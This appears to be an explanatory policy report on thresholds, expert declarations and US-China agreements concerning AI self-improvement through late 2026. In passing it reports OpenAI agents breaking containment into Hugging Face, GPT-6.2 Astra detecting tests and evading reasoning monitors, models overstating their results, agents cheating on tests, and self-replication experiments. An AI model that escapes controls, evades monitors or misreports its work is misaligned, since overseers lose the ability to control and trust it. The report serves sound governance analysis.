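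By this point developers should promptly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only their own staff use. When the paper appeared, the American and British government institutes were testing models only before public release and could not track what companies used internally. Developers should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and the models themselves from stealing the software. A stolen model that can improve itself may become dangerous only months or years after the theft.

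Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for Threshold Two. A developer can notice that improvement has stopped, but when improvement is only slowing, nobody can say with confidence whether it will continue. They call both thresholds, which are nonbinding, "communication tools, not triggers for action". The Beijing signatories wanted to prevent a dangerous ability, while this group asks companies to be ready when it arrives. Governments would hear about the risks and might need new powers to intervene, but the paper does not require their consent for a training run and gives foreign governments no role.

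### What the safety frameworks count as dangerous

The largest American developers have set their own thresholds, mainly in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese counterpart in July 2025. The table draws on these documents and, for some of the American thresholds, on a comparison by The Rundown AI.

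| Framework | Dangerous level | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | *High:* as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* fully automated AI research, one sign of which is sustained progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | *High:* adequate safeguards before release. *Critical:* a halt to development until the company has defined adequate safeguards | OpenAI, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
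| **Anthropic** | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation sharply speeds up development | Security research and comprehensive logging of internal AI development | Anthropic, with a procedure for outside review of its risk reports |
| **Google** | *Acceleration:* use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. *Automation:* the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An internal "governance function" |
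| **Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI** | A red line for uncontrolled autonomous AI research, with a yellow line as early warning | *Yellow:* stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. *Red:* suspension of development or deployment | The developer that adopts the framework |

OpenAI was already revising its framework in the summer of 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a model had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking and that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. In November, OpenAI still rated its new models on the High and Critical scale.

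The three American companies measure how much work AI does or how fast research goes, whereas the Beijing sentence depends on permission and help, so an AI could cross one line without crossing the other. A company whose AI did all the research would reach OpenAI's Critical level even if a director explicitly approved every run. A mediocre agent that retrained itself overnight without permission would breach the Beijing line but might not reach any company's threshold.

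Anthropic admits that its threshold has been hard to apply. Part of the difficulty is that one condition, AI replacing all of the company's researchers, is very hard to meet. Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of the research almost instantly, while people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace. The company would still need some researchers, but its research would go nearly ten times as fast. The alternative condition, sharp acceleration, is meant to cover such a case, but someone has to decide how much acceleration counts as sharp.

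Google avoids part of the testing problem by also looking at whether its models are speeding up its own AI research. It treats this as useful evidence because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use models for AI research, whereas for other dangers, outsiders might work harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, much as the Venice group recommended. However, if a model sets off an alert and Google judges it still far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That can be sensible when the original estimate was too cautious, but Google makes the decision itself and has an interest in continuing.

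Google also partly closes the gap in the Venice text that might let a company claim that using a model to train its successor was not "deployment". Google counts high-risk use by its own staff as deployment and requires a safety case for it. But further development of the model requires no safety case and only has to meet the security conditions. Google also says its recommended security levels will do little good unless all leading developers adopt them.

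In the 2025 tests against the Chinese framework, no model crossed even the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, but a few reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Companies as their own judges

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet its High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it, did not meet the threshold. Astra's rating required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before the release, but not to get anyone else's approval. The company increased its monitoring and its checks on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with acknowledging the rating openly but doesn't expect the precautions to be enough if they are ever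 seriously needed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, has separate sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and in hacking. For self-improvement, it has sections on tests for High ability and on "additional informational assessments", but none on tests for Critical ability, even though that is the level closest to what the Beijing signatories feared.

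Outsiders have also been less involved in testing for self-improvement. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that it was the only tracked danger without an external evaluator in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Outside groups, including American and British government bodies, had helped test for the others. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has reached a threshold, since a company has a large commercial interest in the answer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's latest version, welcomes several changes but similarly criticizes thin rules on governance and reliance on internal judgment.

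OpenAI has since moved towards checks during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Of the companies' proposals described here, this is the closest to the approval before training that the Beijing and Venice texts left out. But OpenAI was still writing the rules, and it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

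### The claim about self-replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that existing AI models had crossed the red line on self-replication. Critics replied that the models had acted on instructions and faced few of the obstacles of a real escape, so the result was weaker than the announcement suggested. Two of the Fudan researchers later helped write *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, which cites their paper as a warning but does not discuss the dispute.

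### How much of the work AI does

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic has reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code and has carried out about 800 hours of AI safety experiments, according to a July 2026 article in China's *Economic Observer*. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code. Yet Wang Lingyi reports, in a survey of self-improving AI on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, that only 11.9% of pull requests (changes that programmers submit for review) went through with very little human interaction. So people were still substantially involved in most changes.

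The share of code written by agents is therefore a poor measure of how close AI development is to the Beijing line. It could reach 100% while engineers still chose every experiment, checked every change and approved every run, or stay at 80% while they stopped reading what the agents wrote.

Threshold One is a better guide, and some developers may already have reached it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. If AI help caused all of that speed-up, giving up the help would halve the pace. Laying off half the researchers would probably slow progress less, because those who stayed would keep their agents and have twice as many chips each. On these assumptions, Anthropic is past the threshold. But METR did not attribute all of the speed-up to AI, and test scores are only a rough measure of research output.

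Google was more cautious in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI was automating some parts of the process, with people still involved. Anthropic may have automated more than Google, or the two estimates may measure different things, since the companies used different methods. Even a doubling of speed would be well short of the fivefold acceleration that OpenAI treats as a sign of its Critical level.

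OpenAI also publishes a single score for self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, speeding up programs that run on chips, running experiments and helping improve another model. Zhao Zhimin, also writing on Huxiu, warns that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them. A score of 57.9% does not mean AI is 57.9% of the way to improving itself, or even that the model completed 57.9% of the tasks.

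### Improving a system and inventing a better method

Research systems can now change themselves in limited ways. The agent AIDE² rewrote its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Another such agent, ELITE, raised its score on a programming test from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. Wang also describes an experiment in which a fairly small model edited its own weights. Its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds. Even smaller models either gained nothing from the method or got worse.

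These results do not yet show recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to get better both at its tasks and at producing its next version. Later versions of AIDE² did better on new tasks and cheated less on their tests, but, as Zhao points out, nobody has shown that they were better at producing the next version. Cost is another limit. In one study that Wang cites, checking whether changes had worked accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total cost, so a system that became much quicker at proposing changes would save little.

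Epoch AI, an American research group, tested the harder skill directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so they were not really inventing one.

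The test is good evidence that these two models could not take over the most creative part of the work, but weaker evidence against rapid automation in general. A laboratory could still work much faster with AI that can test hundreds of ordinary ideas, even if the AI's ideas are never as good as those of the laboratory's best researchers. The test also covered only one problem, and the models that will train the next generation are newer than the ones Epoch AI tested first.

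Some forecasters expect the remaining gap to close soon. In a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, every contributor expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments substantially slowed the work. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The contributors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

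Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If the speed-up comes mostly from help with code, it may not spread to choosing goals and inventing methods. But if the forecast for 2027 is right, there is little time to wait for better evidence. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most of the safety practices they had in mind would take more than two years to prepare, so even a developer that started at once would not finish before the spring of 2027.

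### A Chinese roadmap with five levels

In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They treat AI that can build its successors as a milestone to work towards. In The Rundown AI's summary of their scale, a system at Level 1 carries out upgrades designed by people. At Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4 it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt once it is in use. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

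The researchers classified 491 existing papers, placing 75.4% at the first two levels and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an unsolved problem, so a Level 5 rating does not mean that a system can build better versions of itself indefinitely. The researchers expect the fastest progress in programming, where a system can test a change immediately, while feedback in robotics and medicine is slower and more expensive.

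At Level 5, people could still set the system's goals, protect the tests from interference, control its access to computing and veto a release. The scale therefore measures who directs the improvement, not how fast or dangerous it is. A slow Level 5 system in a locked laboratory might worry OpenAI's safety staff less than a very fast Level 2 system.

A proposal in the *Economic Observer* two months earlier based regulation on five levels. The article faults OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for concentrating on capability and catastrophic risk instead of breaking up the loop by which AI improves AI. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra rules, but a system that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. Complete self-improvement without supervision would in principle be illegal, and experiments with it would need a joint international assessment.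 People would have to approve every major change before deployment, and no single system could propose a change, make it and judge the result. The proposal goes further towards shared approval authority than the companies' frameworks, but it comes from a newspaper and is not Chinese policy.

### Which readings of the line AI has crossed

Read literally, the Beijing line covers even small improvements and requires human assistance as well as approval. AI has crossed the line on this reading, because nobody helped AIDE² with its rewrites. The underlying model stayed the same, so a regulator can learn little about the danger from this crossing. A law based on this reading would forbid some fairly harmless software.

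Whether models have crossed the copying part of the line depends on what "able to" includes. If a model need only copy itself when told to, on a machine where nothing blocks it, the Fudan result supports the claim that models have crossed it. If a model has to get past a developer's real security and keep running elsewhere, the Fudan experiment doesn't show that any model can.

Under the reading closest to the signatories' fear, a model crosses the line when it can do all the work of creating a successor at least as capable as itself. The public evidence suggests that no model can do this yet. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were far from matching the human training method, Google still finds people involved in the parts of research that AI is automating, and OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical. But a laboratory could already have a stronger model that has crossed the line without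 outsiders knowing.

Under the other main reading, a skilled model is acceptable as long as people control the chips it would need. No current test can settle whether they do. Testers can let a model attack the controls and record whether it gets through. If it fails, they learn only that those controls held against that attempt. The model may not have tried, or it may succeed against the next version of the software. The breakout by OpenAI's agents shows that a model getting past its controls is not a remote possibility.

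No one can yet measure whether people still give real "assistance". Companies publish the share of code that AI writes, but a regulator would need to know who proposed each experiment, who understood it and who could have stopped it. Some of this information could come from the logs that Anthropic plans to keep, and some from the controlled trials that Clymer and colleagues suggest, in which a developer measures how much AI agents help its staff.

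Reassuring test results are harder to trust when a model may be deceiving its testers. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Google's practice of looking at the speed of its own research avoids part of this problem, because a model that held back in its daily work would not be speeding up research. But only Google has those figures, so a regulator, at home or abroad, would have to get them from the company.

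## Expert statements in 2026: the London dialogue and the calls to limit self-improvement

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the four founders of the series (Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin) signed a statement there with other researchers. The statement concerns the risk that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals might use AI to attack computer networks or spread disease. It contains no call to limit AI that improves itself. Other groups, most of them mainly Western, took up the subject of self-improving AI over the next six months.

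### What the London statement asks for

The signatories expected AI to let less skilled attackers do harm and to increase the harm that any attacker could do. Hacking worried them most. The best AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and the signatories predicted that groups with "minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological attacks to follow more slowly.

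They asked states to treat this as a common threat and said the United States and China had a "particular responsibility" for coordination. The English and Chinese versions, both printed in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), define the attackers differently. In the English version, non-state actors include any non-governmental group with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while in the Chinese they are people acting without a government's authorisation. Private hackers under contract to an intelligence service would count only under the English definition, so a government that employs such hackers could accept the Chinese text more easily.

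The strongest request is for governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of hacking ability, above which a model would need testing before deployment and perhaps a delay while others repaired the flaws it could exploit. The signatories wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not specify whether states would make this compact with each other or with their own developers, and the Chinese term, literally a legal contract, fits either. They considered delay particularly important for models with published weights, which a developer cannot take back. The London statement was stricter on this point than the Chinese scholars' draft AI law of March 2024, which had exempted free, open-source models.

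For biology, the signatories proposed graded oversight based on laboratory safety levels. Authorities would get early access to the most worrying models so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. The same arrangement would suit models that are good at AI research, but the signatories did not extend it to them. Each leading AI country would also develop its own capacity to test models. American and Chinese officials would share information about threats, but neither side could delay a model in the other's country.

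These rules would do little to slow self-improvement. Suppose a model crosses the hacking threshold and its developer has to delay the public release by six months. Under the statement, the company's researchers could still use the model during the delay, and it may have helped train a better one by the time it is released.

The signatories came closest to discussing AI that improves itself when they warned that AI agents can help build specialised biological models. They mentioned loss of control only in the last paragraph, where they called the current trouble with hacking a warning about this and other later risks.

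### Why London dealt with another danger

The signatories gave urgency as their reason, and other evidence supports it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new models had abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Scientists broadly expected hacking ability at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to spread, causing disruption within months.

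Other explanations, such as timing, are inference. Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement in June, after the London meeting. It reported that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face came after that. But timing can't explain everything, because IDAIS participants had drawn a red line on self-improvement two years earlier and the Safe AI Forum had already held a workshop on automated AI research.

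Politics may also have influenced the choice of subject. Both governments lose if a criminal gang shuts down a hospital, and neither falls behind the other by admitting it. A limit on self-improvement would restrict the leading developers in both countries, and each government would want proof that the other was complying. Scientists who hoped officials would act on their text therefore had a reason to choose the easier subject. This is a guess unless a participant describes how the group made its choice.

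Hacking is also easier to test than self-improvement, which matters because a legal compact needs thresholds that officials can apply. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but developers still disagree about how to measure self-improvement.

The founders of the series were still concerned with loss of control. In September, Bengio told an invitation-only meeting at UN headquarters that cybersecurity and human monitoring were necessary but could not be the only safeguards (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). He thought it almost certain that some systems would be "smart enough to go through our defenses" if AI kept getting more capable and nobody learned how to give it the goals people intend.

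### The Singapore research agenda

A month after London, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. All four IDAIS founders sat on the steering committee, as did Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. The contributors included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Leading developers from both countries therefore worked on the same text, which had not happened in Geneva or at the Beijing dialogue.

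The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), had come out of a similar meeting in April 2025. It listed skill at AI research among the abilities that testers should assess, because that skill could help a system escape human control. Song, Xue and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough to do so.

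By 2026 the contributors were more worried. They wrote that developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, to build new models and to check the safety of others. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that this could speed up progress beyond what society can manage, and that it already makes it harder for companies to understand whether their own safety checks work. The contributors asked for research on:

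- measuring how far AI has taken over AI research, for instance from the division of work between people and AI, or from whether automated safety research keeps pace with automated work on capabilities;
- how plausible and how close an "intelligence explosion" is, meaning self-improvement too fast for people to manage;
- red lines precise enough to apply in practice;
- secure systems that would let outside authorities know about internal uses of AI above regulatory thresholds.

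The last of these would help because, as the contributors point out, hidden internal use may be a barrier to international agreements. One state can hardly hold another to a limit on work it cannot see. But an authority that knows a company is using a model to train its successor still needs a legal power to stop the work, and the contributors did not propose one.

The drafters say nothing about approval, but that is weak evidence of what they would accept. They call the text a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and they excluded policy research from the start. Officials from Singapore, India, Britain and the European Union also contributed, which gave the drafters another reason to avoid telling governments what to forbid.

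### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

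The signatories warned that people would find it harder to control AI, but they did not ask for a specific red line on self-improvement or propose a body to approve successor models. They wanted governments to build on existing international rules and companies' voluntary promises, and to hold every advanced developer to the same thresholds. Leaving out a list of red lines made the call easier to sign but left the hardest work to governments, as the difficulty of interpreting the Beijing sentence shows.

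Governments will not meet the deadline, because with less than four weeks of the year left, there is no time to negotiate enforceable red lines. In late September 2026, organisations behind the call were still urging them to open negotiations. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that a UN scientific panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", but the warning did not commit governments to act.

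### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists Nobel laureates, nuclear researchers, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the participants, but names no Chinese developer.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. It states that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and no government should allow it, unless there are means to monitor the systems and stop them if necessary.

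This is weaker than the Beijing sentence, which required human approval and assistance. The Rome participants required only a way to watch and a way to stop, so a company with good monitoring and a reliable off switch could let AI do all the work on its successor. The term "fully-automated" narrows the rule further, since a company could argue that one engineer's monthly sign-off exempts its project.

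The Rome text is clearer about who is responsible. If a government should not "permit" something, it presumably has the power to refuse it, so the developer's own government would be the natural one to give approval. The participants did not name a regulator or give other states a say, but they did call for shared mechanisms, including verification, that would make a coordinated slowdown possible.

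A company may also be wrong about whether it can monitor its systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. OpenAI could probably have claimed beforehand that it met the Rome condition, so the rule needs someone outside the company to check such claims. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the declaration a useful starting point that governments still had to turn into rules.

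### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading Western developers published their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, although some accounts date it to the 29th. It had 1,134 signatures that evening, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). All but 18 of the first 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so Chinese developers played at most a small part.

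The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by then. This is weak evidence of what most employees think, but the 4% included many of the people who decide on training runs. Their counterparts had not signed the Beijing statement.

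They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Pacing is different from approving successor models. An agreement could, for example, limit how much computing power each developer spends on automated research, which would slow all of them without requiring an official to judge whether any particular model was safe. The signatories did not choose a method or say who would run it. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. In June, Anthropic had similarly favoured a pause only if several well-resourced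 developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected that the statement plays down the danger. He thought security measures and oversight would be useless once self-improvement was seriously under way. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it because people who disagree about the size of the risk could all support preparing for it. That defence is reasonable for a first step, but it also means that signing the statement does not show that someone would accept an actual limit.

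### From pacing to limits

Three non-profits went further during the UN General Assembly in September: the French AI safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, which had organised the meeting where Bengio spoke. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, none of them recognisably Chinese. The signatories included FAR.AI, which had run the first IDAIS meeting.

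The signatories objected that companies set their own limits, measure themselves against them and judge the result. They wanted governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent experts would verify. Agreeing on one would take some negotiation, because the companies define their thresholds differently.

An independent authority would then have the power to enforce the rules. Developers would have to show this authority that their most capable systems meet safety requirements "including for internal deployment". That phrase closes the gap the Venice text left around a company's use of its own models. Auditors, rather than the companies, would decide what to test and could publish their findings.

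Of all the texts from 2026, this one comes closest to calling for approval by somebody outside the company. The signatories asked all governments to negotiate international thresholds and an authority able to verify them, but verifying thresholds is a smaller power than refusing a training run. They did not specify whether the enforcing authority would be national or international. They also did not define "limit", which could mean a ban above the threshold, a cap on speed or a licence requirement.

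The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also signed, wanted companies to act without waiting for such negotiations. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) repeated a request by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit self-improvement immediately. Brakel evidently thought Western limits would not be enough, as he also asked governments to invest in verification technology built into computer hardware so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States.

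### The October letter on containment

More than 400 scientists took a narrower approach on 13 October. Their letter called for an international body to set common standards for containing AI systems and record every failure, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Developers would report each security incident in which a model broke containment, and the reports would eventually become public. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) reports that the signatories came from more than thirty countries. Nearly 70 were Canadian.

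*Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that they also wanted models capable of hacking to have no internet access by default. None of these accounts mentions a demand about self-improvement. But the proposed public record of failures would show how often containment does not work, which matters for interpreting the Beijing sentence that allows highly skilled models if people keep them contained.

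Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) mentions enforcement in its headline, but BetaKit describes only setting standards and tracking failures. The proposed body would not approve training runs. If it were limited to the tasks BetaKit describes, it could embarrass a careless developer but would have no power to stop the developer's work.

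### How far each group would go

| Text | Who took part | What it asks on self-improvement | Who would approve or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IDAIS London**, April 2026 | Chinese and Western scientists | Nothing specific; loss of control is a later warning | National authorities test for hacking and biological risks |
| **Singapore Consensus**, July 2026 | Scientists, officials and developers, many of them Chinese | Research on measurement and usable red lines | Outside authorities would know about some internal uses |
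| **Global Call**, September 2025 | More than 200 public figures and experts | No specific red line | Enforcement by unspecified means |
| **Rome Declaration**, July 2026 | Nobel laureates and other experts | None that is fully automated without the means to monitor and halt it | Governments, by implication |
| **Pacing the Frontier**, July 2026 | Staff of American developers | Tools to control the pace later | Not specified |
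| **AI Safety Connect**, September 2026 | Mainly Western non-profits | A limit until it is safe | An independent authority, with verified international thresholds |
| **Containment letter**, October 2026 | More than 400 scientists | No demand reported | An international body sets standards and records failures |

Neither the London statement nor the Singapore Consensus, the two 2026 texts with strong Chinese participation, calls for restraint on AI self-improvement. The mainly Western texts differ considerably. AI Safety Connect calls for a limit now, while the developers want only the means to impose one later.

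Brakel contributed to the Singapore Consensus two months before he called for immediate limits, as did FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, and two people from AI Safety Connect. They accepted modest wording in Singapore and supported much stronger wording in New York. The difference therefore comes partly from the purpose of each text, and not simply from Chinese scientists holding the others back. A research agenda that needs the agreement of officials and rival companies will be more cautious than a campaign statement.

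The Beijing statement is also evidence against that conclusion, because 13 of its 25 signatories were based in China and they accepted a red line on self-improvement. But a red line was easier to accept in March 2024, when developers were much further from reaching it. In 2026 it would affect work that companies in both countries are doing, and no new text shows that the same scientists would sign it again.

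London's legal compact is the firmest commitment among the 2026 texts with strong Chinese participation. It would come close to what AI Safety Connect wants if its signatories added skill at AI research to the thresholds and applied the rules to internal use. They would still have to decide whether the states in the compact could object to each other's models.

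## What governments have agreed to, 2024 to December 2026

American and Chinese presidents agreed four times between November 2024 and November 2026 to manage some danger from AI together. They dealt first with nuclear weapons, then misuse by terrorists and other private attackers, then serious incidents, and last military decisions in general. The terms they have made public do not mention AI that improves itself, and do not give anyone the authority to approve a new model. A few other official texts come closer to addressing the scientists' worry about self-improvement. Of these, an American executive order of June 2026 deals most directly with the approval of new models, and it rejects such approval.

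### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi endorsed them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. One problem was that Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch and recommends that in later talks the governments first agree on who should take part. Diplomats can agree in general terms that AI should be safe, but agreeing on a test of whether a model could train its successor requires engineers from both sides.

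In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Like the Beijing sentence, this agreement reserves a decision for people, but it was much easier to accept. In each country a handful of people already decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither government had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Companies decide whether to train a new model, and their staff already leave much of the work to AI. A government that promised human approval for successor models would first have to take some authority over those companies.

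The presidents did not provide for inspections, and neither gained a say in the other's decisions. Little cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, according to The Standard.

### Misuse by private attackers, May 2026

In May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) takes this as a sign that even these rivals agree about the worst dangers.

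The Chinese record is less detailed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. In that short account, he mentioned neither a protocol nor rogue actors. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced even the dialogue. Trump replied "We talked about it" when Fox News asked whether the two countries had agreed on any guardrails.

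Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, who had travelled with Trump, said the two countries agreed to continue talking as the technology develops. He called such conversations productive but added that "it's also our job to run the fastest" (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*). The evidence for the protocol is therefore mainly Bessent's statement, and in May the protocol was still a plan.

A protocol that kept thieves away from advanced models would still address one gap in the Beijing sentence, under which a thief's approval counts as human approval. But it would leave the companies that build those models free to automate their research. The IDAIS participants in London had also taken up the issue of non-state attackers a month before the visit.

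### The September dialogue and the incident channel

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. A few days earlier, Vice-Premier He Lifeng had met Bessent in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). AI therefore came to the two presidents as part of a trade negotiation led by officials who work mainly on trade.

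After the visit each government published what the two had agreed on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They match almost word for word. Each sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The differences are small:

- The White House wrote of "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, and the Chinese State Council wrote of AI.
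- The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government evidently did not feel bound by this. Trump uses the term for AI as a whole, so the two texts probably mean the same thing for now, but they could be read differently later. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could point out that the model involved was not superintelligent.

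The channel is the closest any of these agreements comes to the joint emergency planning that the scientists proposed in Venice. It would let officials in one country warn the other at once, but neither government has explained what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither has said publicly who would staff the channel, either. A government might also hesitate to tell its main competitor about a failure at one of its own leading companies.

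The channel would not cover most self-improvement. When a company lets its agents train a new model and the run goes as planned, the company has no incident to report. Yet such a run may be exactly what the Beijing signatories wanted to prevent. Even the weakest form of shared approval authority would give a foreign government notice before the run, whereas the channel gives notice only after an accident.

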